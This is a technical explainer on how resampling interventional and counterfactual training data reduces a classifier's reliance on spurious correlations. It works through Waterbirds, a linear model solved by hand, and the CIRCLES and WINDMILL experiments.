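# Resampling training data with interventional examples to remove spurious correlations

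## Spurious correlations, interventions and resampling

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when conditions change. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise a waterbird by the lake behind it, then fail on a gull standing in a field. One remedy is to add examples in which someone has deliberately broken the pattern (interventional data), and to draw these few examples disproportionately often during training (resampling).

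*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test case, Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives counts for the other groups, but its table swaps land and water. The corrected counts are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water, so bird and background match in 95% of the images.

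The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model f with the smallest average error on the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. Every image has equal weight, so the 240 images in which bird and background disagree make up only 5% of the total. A rule that used only the background would be right on the other 95%. A group is one combination of label and spurious feature, here bird and background. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on its worst group, a figure called the worst-group accuracy.

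The shape of the bird is a core feature because it reflects the label under every condition of interest. The background is a spurious feature because it is correlated with the label in the training data but not after an intervention or a shift in the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Identifying the background as spurious therefore takes more than a single set of photographs; it requires outside knowledge or data in which the background and the label are no longer correlated.

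### A causes B, and both shape X

A causal graph helps work out which data would break the link. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The smallest useful graph has an arrow from A to B and arrows from both to the input X, so that X = g(A, B, U), where U is everything else that affects the input.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) illustrates the graph with chest X-rays. A is pneumonia and B is fluid around the lungs. Pneumonia can cause the fluid, and both leave traces in the image. In observational data, which hospitals collect without interfering with how it arises, fluid and pneumonia often occur together, so a model trained to predict pneumonia can lower its error by using the traces of fluid. But fluid has other causes, so the model may diagnose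 pneumonia from fluid that something else caused.

An earlier paper, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023), collects the common explanations for why a model would use B when A has left traces of its own. The traces of B may be simpler, and neural networks tend to learn simple features first. Or examples in which A and B agree may so outnumber the rest that errors on the rest hardly matter. Noise is another explanation, which *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyzes for a linear model in which the core feature causes the label. The spurious feature gets a weight of zero if the core feature is measured exactly, but it gets some weight if the measurement is noisy, because it then supplies information that the noise has hidden.

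A hard intervention on B sets its value regardless of the value of A, for example by tossing a coin. This deletes the arrow from A to B and leaves the arrows into X unchanged. Before the intervention, the joint probability of A and B is P(A) · P(B | A). Afterwards it is P(A) · P′(B), where P′ is the distribution of the coin. B then contains no information about A, so a model that predicts A from B does no better than guessing.

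If A causes B, setting A by coin toss does not remove the correlation, because B still follows A. But if the two variables share a hidden common cause and neither affects the other, setting either one is enough to make them independent. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, with the shape and colour of a digit as the two variables.

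### Four kinds of counterexample data

A counterexample is a training example in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, regardless of how it was obtained. Counterexamples can come from several sources that differ considerably in what they guarantee, though papers often treat these sources as the same.

A true intervention gives the strongest guarantee that A and B are independent. If a coin decides B, then B is independent of A by design, and there is no need to know why the two were correlated before. Not every interventional example is a counterexample to the correlation, since a fair coin makes two binary variables agree half the time. The guarantee covers only the interventional data, and pooling it with the observational data brings back a weaker correlation. It also assumes that the intervention works. Sreekumar and Boddeti point out that an imperfect intervention leaves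 B partly dependent on its causes, and that interventional data can be hard to get in areas such as drug testing and autonomous driving.

Edited examples, or counterfactual examples, imitate an intervention on existing data. Kaushik and colleagues analyse a collection of film reviews in which human editors changed each review just enough to reverse its verdict. An edited review of a horror film keeps the word "horror" but gets the opposite label. In the original data "horror" went with negative reviews, but in the combined set it appears once with each label in every such pair. The method uses matched pairs instead of random values, and any feature the editors leave unchanged is exactly balanced between the labels.

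All this depends on the editors changing all of the core features and nothing else. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) considers what happens when they change only some. If the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the editors reverse every "yes" by inserting a negation word, the model will rely on negation and neglect everything else. The paper proves for a simple model that adding examples in which only a small subset of the core features has been edited can be worse than adding no edited examples.

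Images are usually edited with a generator, whose quality matters at least as much as the causal graph. Reddy and colleagues trained classifiers on digits whose shape, colour and background went together 95% of the time, then tested them on digits without this correlation. ERM scored 50.1%. Adding images from a diffusion model, with the digit set independently of the colours, raised accuracy to 73.8%, but making the same intervention with a generative adversarial network lowered it to 41.0%. They also tried CutMix, which builds new images from patches of old ones. Each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour, so the correlation remains, and accuracy fell to 32.0%.

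Data from different environments, such as regions, hospitals or years, come with a weaker guarantee, which does not include independence. In the example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, cows and green backgrounds are strongly linked in every environment, but the strength of the link varies. Methods that use such data need the spurious link to vary while the core link stays fixed, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states outright. Resampling by environment cannot remove the spurious link. For example, if the background matches the animal in 90% of the pictures from one region and 80% from another, giving the two regions equal weight produces a match of 85%.

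Invariant risk minimisation instead searches for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that the linear version can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments to learn from. An intervention is a change of environment in which the modeller knows that two particular variables have become independent. Sreekumar and Boddeti criticise much of the earlier work for not using this knowledge.

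Other minority examples occur naturally, such as a pneumonia patient without fluid around the lungs. Most experiments use the rare groups in Waterbirds to represent them, although the dataset is itself artificial. Within the minority examples alone, the label and the spurious feature are no more independent than in the majority. All 240 of the rare Waterbirds images show a bird against the background usually paired with the other type of bird, so a model trained only on these images could learn the rule in reverse. The variables become independent only when the minority is weighted against the majority, and only if they have been labelled.

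Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show how much this last condition matters. They trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, with a band of red or blue noise at the top of each image as the spurious feature, and tested them on images where colour and digit were unrelated. Training on the correlated data gave 72% accuracy overall and 38% on the worst group. Balancing digit against colour raised these to 88% and 84%. When they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the digit, and balanced only the colour, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% on the worst group. An intervention on the colour alone would presumably also have left the cross's correlation with the digit in place.

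Schrouff and colleagues also prove that balancing is not always equivalent to deleting an arrow from the graph. The two are equivalent for the coloured digits, but they can differ when the input causes the label, as when the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful. In such cases, balancing can create a dependence between the core and spurious features.

### Ways to rebalance

Counterexamples are usually scarce, whatever their source, but there are several ways to increase their influence on training. Oversampling keeps all the data and raises the probability of drawing the rare examples. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups once, before training starts, until every group is as small as the smallest. Loss weighting keeps all examples at their natural frequency but multiplies the error on each rare one by some factor. Another option is to change the batches,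 the small sets of examples from which a network computes each update. Ordinary ERM mixes examples from all sources in a batch, but one can instead fill separate batches from each source and give them equal weight.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out that drawing an example ten times as often has the same average effect as multiplying its loss by ten. They also warn that the terms for these methods are used inconsistently. Idrissi and colleagues, for example, use "reweighting" for what LaBonte, Hill and colleagues call upsampling, which changes the sampling probabilities and not the loss.

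Subsampling can aim for the same proportions, but it discards data. Four equal groups of 56 would leave only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) raises this as a drawback when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. However, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites work on very large models in which discarding majority examples reduced the error on the minority, while giving minority examples more weight did not. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise a few examples that it is trained on repeatedly.

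The other choice is what to balance. Source balancing gives observational and interventional data equal weight, regardless of how many examples there are of each. Sreekumar and Boddeti do this with separate batches and call the result ERM-Resampled. Source balancing requires only a record of where each example came from.

Group balancing gives equal weight to every combination of label and spurious feature, so it needs a label for the spurious feature on every training example, or a good guess at it. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that guesses can be enough. In a single training run on Waterbirds, rebalancing by inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many minority images as there were.

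Under group balancing, each waterbird on land is sampled about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Schrouff and colleagues use a milder version, which they call joint balancing. If Y is the label and Z the spurious feature, each example gets the weight P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z). This weighting makes Y and Z independent while preserving the overall shares of waterbirds and of land backgrounds, and it reduces the ratio from about 62 to about 19. Sampling as many waterbirds as landbirds balances the classes but does not make bird and background independent.

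### The two losses

Let β be the interventional share, meaning the fraction of training examples that are interventional before any resampling. Write L_obs for the average loss on observational data and L_int for the average loss on interventional data. Plain ERM minimises

L_plain = (1 − β) · L_obs + β · L_int

and source balancing minimises

L_balanced = L_obs + L_int

β has disappeared from the second formula. In one of Sreekumar and Boddeti's experiments there are 40,000 training examples and β is 0.01, which makes 39,600 observational examples and 400 interventional ones. Source balancing then amounts to drawing each interventional example (1 − β)/β = 99 times as often as each observational one. It does not create any new examples, of course. There are still only 400 to learn from.

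Suppose that B always equals A in the observational data and that a fair coin sets B in the interventional data. A rule that predicts A from B alone is right on every observational example and wrong on half of the interventional ones. A second rule uses the core feature and is wrong on a fraction e of each. If the loss counts errors, the spurious rule has a loss of β/2 under plain ERM and the core rule has a loss of e. At β = 0.01, ERM therefore selects the spurious rule if the core rule is wrong more than 0.5% of the time. Under source balancing the losses are 1/2 and 2e, so the spurious rule is selected only if the core rule is wrong more than 25% of the time.

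Real models can mix the two features. B still agrees with A in three quarters of the balanced training data, so source balancing weakens the incentive to use B without removing it. Group balancing would reduce the agreement to half.

Sreekumar and Boddeti used β for the observational share in 2023 and for the interventional share in 2025. In their 2023 paper, plain ERM is robust on an easy task until β reaches about 0.99, which corresponds to about 1% interventional data. From here on, β always means the interventional share, and 2023 β values are converted by subtracting them from one.

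### Measuring the damage

Where there are separate observational and interventional test sets, Sreekumar and Boddeti measure robustness by the relative accuracy drop:

(observational accuracy − interventional accuracy) / observational accuracy

A model that scores 90% on observational data and 60% on interventional data has a relative drop of 0.33. A drop of zero means that the intervention did not change the model's accuracy, which is good only if the model was accurate to begin with. A model that scores 55% on both sets also has a drop of zero, so the drop has to be read alongside the interventional accuracy.

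Worst-group accuracy is the more common measure when there are labelled groups and no intervention, and it is the stricter of the two. For example, with the same fair coin as before, a rule that predicts A from B alone agrees with half of the interventional examples by chance, so its interventional accuracy is 50% and its relative accuracy drop is 0.5. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it is always wrong in the groups where A and B disagree.

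## A linear model solved by hand

A small linear model shows exactly how much incentive remains to use a spurious feature after source balancing. Sreekumar and Boddeti use this model to prove that ERM gives the spurious feature nonzero weight, but they do not calculate that weight. With simple numbers for the constants, the calculation takes only a few lines of algebra.

A and B are now continuous quantities with mean zero, such as the severity of pneumonia and the amount of fluid around the lungs. In observational data B equals A. An intervention gives B a random value that has nothing to do with A. The model receives only a noisy reading of each:

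X_A = A + U_A

X_B = B + U_B

The linear model predicts A as ψ1·X_A + ψ2·X_B, so ψ1 is the weight on the core input and ψ2 the weight on the spurious one. The noise terms U_A and U_B are independent of each other and of A and B. Sreekumar and Boddeti allow a different coefficient on each arrow of the causal graph and a different variance for each variable. Here all of these equal 1 except the variance of U_A, which is s, so a larger s means a noisier core feature.

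### The error after an intervention

On interventional data, the prediction misses A by

(1 − ψ1)·A − ψ1·U_A − ψ2·B − ψ2·U_B

The four terms are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms average out when the miss is squared. The mean squared error is

E_int = (1 − ψ1)² + s·ψ1² + 2·ψ2²

The first two terms come from the core input. One is the error from giving A too little weight, and the other is the error from letting in noise. The last term, 2·ψ2², comes from the spurious input. Half of it is due to B, which is now just a random number, and half to the noise in X_B. A robust model has ψ2 = 0. Its error is lowest at ψ1 = 1/(1 + s), where it equals s/(1 + s).

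On observational data B equals A, so the spurious input also helps to recover A:

E_obs = (1 − ψ1 − ψ2)² + s·ψ1² + ψ2²

### The best weights for a given mix

Let m be the weight of observational data in training. Under plain ERM, m is 1 − β. Under source balancing it is 0.5, whatever β is. Training minimises m·E_obs + (1 − m)·E_int, and setting the slope for each weight to zero gives two equations:

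(1 + s)·ψ1 + m·ψ2 = 1

m·ψ1 + 2·ψ2 = m

Their solution is

ψ1 = (2 − m²) / (2(1 + s) − m²)

ψ2 = m·s / (2(1 + s) − m²)

The numerator of ψ2 agrees with the general result of Sreekumar and Boddeti, where it is the product of the observational share, the noise variance of X_A and some constants that equal 1 here. (One step in their appendix contains a stray factor of 4, but the result is right.) They conclude that ERM is robust only if all the training data are interventional. However, ψ2 is also zero when s = 0.

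The table gives the results for s = 1, where the two inputs are equally noisy. For comparison, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| m | Training mix | ψ1 | ψ2 | Interventional error | Part due to ψ2 | Observational error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% interventional, no resampling | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.768 | 0.215 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 10% interventional, no resampling | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.691 | 0.159 | 0.338 |
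| 0.50 | Source balancing | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.538 | 0.036 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | Interventional data weighted nine to one | 0.499 | 0.025 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.476 |
| 0 | Interventional data only | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the first row, the two weights are almost equal because X_A and X_B are equally good readings of the same quantity in 99% of the data. Source balancing reduces ψ2 by about 60% and the error due to ψ2 by more than 80%, since that error depends on the square of the weight. Having ten times as much interventional data without resampling helps much less.

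Sreekumar and Boddeti simulated the case in the third row with 50,000 training examples, half of them interventional, and 50 random seeds. The ERM models still had some error from the spurious input, while models trained with an extra penalty on dependence between the features for A and for B had almost none.

### Accuracy lost on observational data

As the interventional error falls, the observational error rises from 0.333 to 0.500. Source balancing achieves 86% of the possible reduction in interventional error with 37% of the possible increase in observational error. Going from there to m = 0 is a worse trade-off because it lowers the interventional error by only 0.038 and raises the observational error by 0.104.

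If a fraction q of future cases are observational and the rest are interventional, the average error is lowest when m = q. Plain ERM is therefore best if future cases have the same mix as the training data. Resampling helps only if interventions, or shifts that resemble them, will be more common in use than in training.

Neural networks show a similar tradeoff. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained networks on Windmill, a synthetic dataset of points in a plane, in which B again equals A until someone intervenes. With 1% interventional data, source balancing raised interventional accuracy from 60.2% to 70.2% and lowered observational accuracy from almost 100% to 94.5%. Increasing the interventional share from 1% to 50% had a similar effect on plain ERM, whose interventional accuracy rose to 76.9% while its observational accuracy fell to 93.9%.

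They attribute the drop in performance on observational data to the removal of spurious information. In the linear model this drop is unavoidable, because X_B contains information about A that X_A lacks. But in Windmill the position of a point determines A exactly, so a network that had learned the core rule would score 100% on both observational and interventional data. The trade-off in Windmill must therefore have another cause, most likely that the core rule is hard to learn. Overlapping clusters of points, which no rule can separate without error, would match the linear model more closely.

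### Noise in the core feature

When s = 0, X_A is an exact reading of A. The weights ψ1 = 1 and ψ2 = 0 then give no error on any example, and the mix of data makes no difference. As s grows, so does the spurious weight, and source balancing removes a smaller part of it:

| Noise s | ψ2 at m = 0.99 | ψ2 under source balancing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.026 | 68% |
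| 1 | 0.328 | 0.133 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.439 | 0.205 | 53% |

The weight ratio ψ2/ψ1 is m·s/(2 − m²), which is proportional to the noise s. Without resampling, at m = 0.99, the spurious input outweighs the core one when s exceeds about 1.03. Source balancing raises that threshold to 3.5.

Other linear models give similar results. In the one that Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse, the label is the core feature plus some noise, and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label. With unlimited training data, the share of the weight that goes to the spurious feature is

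core noise variance / (core noise variance + spurious noise variance)

If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, the spurious feature gets 80% of the weight. Ye and colleagues put the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the core feature and 5% for the spurious one. By this formula the background should get no weight, yet ERM networks trained on Waterbirds rely on it. Noise in the core feature is therefore not the only reason networks use spurious features.

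Label noise does not always cause a model to learn a spurious correlation. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a model with noisy labels in which the spurious feature depends on the core feature and not on the label. Because the core feature is measured exactly, the spurious feature adds no further information about the label. They prove that ordinary linear regression then learns no spurious correlation on average. To measure the correlation, they replace the core feature with one from an unrelated example, such as by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and check whether the output still varies with the original label.

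This changes when training includes a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss in order to keep the weights small. In the two-input model, the penalty changes the spurious weight to

ψ2 = m·(s + λ) / ((1 + s + λ)(2 + λ) − m²)

The penalty λ has the same effect in the numerator as noise in the core feature. Even with s = 0, λ = 0.1 gives a spurious weight of 0.074 at m = 0.99 and 0.024 under source balancing. The model relies on both inputs because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight.

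A moderate penalty often improves accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples, the best penalty for such data lies in a range where the spurious correlation is positive and grows with the penalty. Anyone who tunes the penalty on observational data will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

Large networks can behave as if they had a penalty when they have none. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the spurious correlation remained when λ was close to zero. They also proved that a simplified network, with many fixed random features and a trained output layer, makes nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a positive penalty. The reassuring result for s = 0 may therefore not carry over to large networks.

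### More data of the same mix

The formulas for ψ1 and ψ2 use averages over the whole distribution, so they describe a model trained on unlimited data. A finite sample gives weights that scatter around these values. With s = 1 and source balancing, collecting more data in the same proportions only brings ψ2 closer to 0.133.

Statisticians know this problem as residual confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a much noisier measure, reduced it only to 0.33. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times with the noisy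 ratings, ice cream sales appeared to be a significant predictor of deaths in 92% of the runs. Larger samples make this false finding more likely, because they estimate the same spurious relationship more precisely.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false findings were most common when the measurements were moderately noisy, which seems to conflict with the formula for ψ2. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, attribute this peak at moderate noise to the assumption that both predictors are equally noisy. If only the confounder (here the temperature) is measured with noise, the spurious correlation always grows with the noise. The two-input model is consistent with this explanation. If U_A and U_B both have variance s, the spurious weight becomes m·s/((1 + s)² − m²), which first rises with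 s and then falls, because a very noisy X_B is a poor shortcut.

Changing the mix of training data can substantially reduce ψ2, but only if some of the data break the link between A and B. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the spurious feature is a copy of the label with noise of variance 1. The label is the core feature plus noise, whose variance is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best spurious weight is 10/11, or 0.91, in the first environment and 20/21, or 0.95, in the second. Any weighted mixture of the two gives a value in between. Giving more weight to interventional data, however, can bring ψ2 as close to zero as one likes.

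### Shares, repetitions and counts

Since A and B have variance 1, m is also the correlation between them in the training mix. Source balancing reduces this correlation from 0.99 to 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 however much interventional data there is.

The same holds in the binary case with the fair coin. A and B are equal in a fraction m + (1 − m)/2 of the training draws, which is 99.5% without resampling at β = 0.01 and 75% under source balancing. If A is equally often 0 and 1, 75% agreement is again a correlation of 0.5. Group balancing reduces agreement to 50% and the correlation to zero.

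In the earlier case of 400 interventional examples among 40,000, the factor of 99 means that each interventional example comes up about 50 times in 40,000 draws, while a typical observational example comes up once or not at all. But only about 200 of the 400 are counterexamples, and the rest look just like observational data. Group balancing puts the extra weight only on the counterexamples. If A is 0 and 1 equally often, it draws each counterexample about 100 times in 40,000 draws, or about 199 times as often as an example in which A and B agree.

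Suppose the interventional share rises from 1% to 10% and the total stays at 40,000. Then 4,000 examples are interventional, about 2,000 of them counterexamples, and source balancing draws each interventional example only 9 times as often as an observational one. The balanced mix still has m = 0.5, so the linear model gives the same ψ2 as before. If a source-balanced network does better with 10% than with 1%, it is probably because it has more distinct interventional examples to learn from.

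By a standard formula, a sample in which example i has weight wᵢ is about as informative as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² equally weighted examples. Under source balancing, 40,000 examples are about as informative as 1,584 equally weighted ones when 1% are interventional, and 14,400 when 10% are.

Loss weighting has the same average effect as oversampling, but it can make training less stable. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a few examples at a time. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that these estimates can vary much more under weighting than under resampling. In the simplest case they analyse, training with resampling is stable at learning rates of up to 2. With loss weights and a rare group making up 1% of the data, the limit near the solution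 that fits the rare group is about 0.04, because the rare examples seldom appear and each one causes a very large step.

Idrissi and colleagues demonstrate the memorisation of rare examples with a linear classifier whose inputs are a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature is on a larger scale, so the classifier learns it faster, and the noise features let it tell individual training examples apart. Plain ERM used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised the minority by their noise, even though the core feature alone is almost never wrong and, by the reasoning for s = 0, should have been enough. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size led the classifier to use the core feature. Sampling the minority more often had the same effect, but only if training stopped early enough, because worst-group accuracy fell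 as training continued.

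## Easy, difficult and impossible tasks in two synthetic datasets

In the linear model, noise in the core feature can lead training to use the spurious one. Neural networks can also use the spurious feature when the core rule is exact but hard to learn. The 2023 workshop paper by Sreekumar and Boddeti separates these cases with three kinds of task. In an easy task, a simple rule based on the core feature is always right. In a difficult task, an error-free core rule exists but is more complex than the spurious rule. In an impossible task, the core feature is so noisy that every rule based on it makes some errors.

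### Points in a plane

The paper uses two datasets of points in a plane, CIRCLES and WINDMILL. In both, the task is to predict A from a point's coordinates, X1 and X2. As before, B equals A in the observational data and is independent of A in the interventional data.

In CIRCLES the coordinates are

X1 = ±μ + R·cos Θ

X2 = ±μ + R·sin Θ

The sign in the first line is plus if A = 1 and minus if A = 0, and the sign in the second line depends on B in the same way. Θ is a random direction and R a random distance of at most 2, so the points form four round clusters, one for each combination of A and B. The boundary for A is the vertical line X1 = 0 and the boundary for B is the horizontal line X2 = 0, so neither variable is simpler than the other. In the easy version μ is 2.5, which leaves a gap one unit wide between neighbouring clusters. In the impossible version μ is 1.5, so the clusters overlap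 and, by the formulas, the line X1 = 0 misclassifies A for about 2.4% of points.

WINDMILL supplies the difficult tasks. B determines how far a point is from the centre: points with B = 1 lie inside a circle of radius 1, and points with B = 0 lie between this circle and one of radius 2. A determines the direction. There are eight blades, alternating between A = 0 and A = 1, each about 40 degrees wide. (The printed formula spaces blades of the same kind 72 degrees apart, which would make them overlap with the others. A spacing of 90 degrees fits the stated width and leaves small gaps.) The blades are curved, because the formula turns each point through an angle of

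30° · sin(π · λ_off · R / 2)

where R is now the distance from the centre. The parameter λ_off controls the complexity of the boundary for A. At 0.001 the blades are practically straight. At 1 each blade bows to one side, at 2 it forms an S, and at 6 it swings back and forth three times between the centre and the rim. Sreekumar and Boddeti call λ_off the offset wavelength, although a higher value makes the waves shorter. The boundary for B is the same circle throughout.

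The networks had 2, 3 or 4 layers with 10, 20, 40 or 100 hidden units, the small computing elements whose number and arrangement limit how complicated a boundary the network can draw. The interventional share was 1%, 10%, 50% or 90%. Sreekumar and Boddeti give the results as heat maps without printed values, so the sizes of the effects are known only from the labels on the colour scales:

| Task | Training | What varied, besides network size | Labelled range of the relative accuracy drop |
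|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plain ERM | Interventional share | 0 to 0.0125 |
| Easy | Plain ERM, 1% interventional | Shape of the clusters | 0 to 0.010 |
| Difficult | Source balancing | λ_off, from 0.001 to 6 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Difficult | Source balancing, λ_off = 2 | Interventional share | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Impossible | Source balancing | Interventional share | 0.015 to 0.0275 |

For comparison, a model that predicted A from B alone would have a drop of 0.5. The paper does not report the size of the training sets, the number of repetitions or error bars, so small differences between neighbouring cells may be due to chance.

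### Separated clusters

On the easy tasks, source balancing produced no accuracy drop at any interventional share, even 1%. Sreekumar and Boddeti considered this result too trivial to plot and showed plain ERM instead. Plain ERM also kept its accuracy until the share fell to about 1%, where it dropped by only around one percent. The comparison of losses predicts this when the core rule is never wrong.

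However, the networks may have used B even though their accuracy did not drop. In the easy version of CIRCLES, a straight boundary through the origin can tilt by about 10 degrees from the vertical before it touches a cluster. At that angle, the weight on X2 is 19% of the weight on X1, yet accuracy is still 100% on both observational and interventional data.

Sreekumar and Boddeti also stretched the clusters into ellipses, with plain ERM and 1% interventional data. The ratio of the vertical to the horizontal radius ranged from 0.1 to 10. The drop stayed below 1% and appeared only at ratios of 1 or more, where it shrank as the clusters became taller. Their suggested explanation is that wide clusters leave fewer boundaries that fit the training data without error. (The printed formula for CIRCLES swaps the two radii, which leaves some doubt about the direction of the effect.)

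### Statistical and geometric skew

Sreekumar and Boddeti modelled their easy tasks on those in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). They contrast their networks, which were robust, with the maximum-margin classifiers in that paper, which failed. A maximum-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points.

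The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The simplest task that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse has four distinct points, in which the core and spurious features are each 1 or −1. If all four points occur, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature however strong the correlation is, but gradient descent that stops after a finite time still uses it.

The reason is what they call statistical skew. Let p be the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At the start of training all examples have about the same loss, so the first step changes the core weight in proportion to 1 and the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps can undo this, but they become very small as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution after training time t has an upper bound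 proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t

With 1% interventional data and a fair coin, plain ERM gives a p of 0.995 and a numerator of 5.3. Source balancing lowers p to 0.75 and the numerator to 1.1. Group balancing lowers the numerator to zero.

Geometric skew depends on which distinct examples there are, not on how often training repeats them. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on images that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate many examples than to separate a few. If the spurious feature takes care of the majority, the core weights have to deal only with the minority and can be smaller overall. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. For a spurious feature that is 1 or −1, the maximum-margin classifier gives it a weight w with

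1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 1, w cannot be positive, but when r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature changes the output by at least 1.2. The training points nearest the boundary are on the correct side by an output of only 1, so this change moves them to the wrong side.

To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced set in which every image appeared with both values of the spurious feature. They then duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority examples ten to one. Networks trained on the duplicated set were less robust, although it contained no new images.

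Resampling can reduce statistical skew but not geometric skew, because repeating an example adds no new point. CIRCLES probably has little geometric skew. In two dimensions, even a hundred or so points outline a cluster fairly well, and the gap is wide enough that a slight tilt in the decision boundary does little harm. Neither is true of photographs, so the success of source balancing with 1% interventional data on the easy tasks may not carry over to them.

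### Curved blades

Source balancing was not enough on WINDMILL. The accuracy drop grew with λ_off for a fixed network size, and larger networks had a smaller drop at the same λ_off. Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that networks learn shortcuts when a task is disproportionately difficult for their capacity (the range of functions they can represent).

At λ_off = 2, the drop also shrank for every network size as the interventional share rose. Under source balancing, this improvement must come from more distinct interventional examples.

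The simplest explanation for the effect of capacity is that a small network can represent something close to a circle but not eight curved blades. Speed of learning may also matter. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied it with strings of 1s and −1s. A core function of the string determined the label, and a simpler, spurious function of other positions agreed with the label in a fraction p of examples. The networks took longer to learn the core function when the spurious one was simpler. A stronger correlation made little difference up to a threshold, after which the learning time rose steeply.

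Qiu and colleagues also calculate how much a spurious feature slows learning. Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature and predicts the corresponding label with probability p. The examples that agree with the spurious feature make up a fraction p of the data, and each has a remaining error of 1 − p. The other examples make up a fraction 1 − p, with a remaining error of p. The average remaining error is 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 when there is no correlation. The signal for learning the core feature is therefore

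4p(1 − p)

times as strong as it would be without the correlation. This is 2% at p = 0.995 and 75% at p = 0.75. Source balancing at an interventional share of 1% thus makes the signal about 38 times stronger at this stage of training.

With an unlimited supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core function perfectly, even at p = 0.99. But their analysis suggests that a small network may never do so, because hidden units that have learned the spurious feature tend to keep it, which may leave too few others to learn the core one. This is consistent with the finding that larger networks do better on WINDMILL.

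### Overlapping clusters

More interventional data also reduced the drop on the impossible tasks, but here larger networks did worse than smaller ones, especially when interventional data were scarce. All the labelled drops lie between 0.015 and 0.0275, so network size and interventional share together change the drop by only slightly more than one percentage point. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested only one amount of overlap.

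The dataset's construction explains why the drops are so small. On observational data, the diagonal line X1 + X2 = 0 separates the two clusters perfectly, while the core rule X1 = 0 is wrong on 2.4% of points. Using B can therefore raise observational accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. On interventional data with a fair coin, the diagonal is wrong on 25% of points because it cuts through the middle of the two clusters in which A and B disagree. Of these two lines, plain ERM would select the diagonal at interventional shares below about 9%, while source balancing would select the core rule at every share.

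A network can also combine the two rules, using X1 where the clusters do not overlap and B only in the strip where X1 is between −0.5 and 0.5. Such a rule can be right on every observational point and is wrong on at most 4.3% of interventional ones. The measured drops are within this range, which suggests that the networks mostly used the core feature and relied on B where the clusters overlap.

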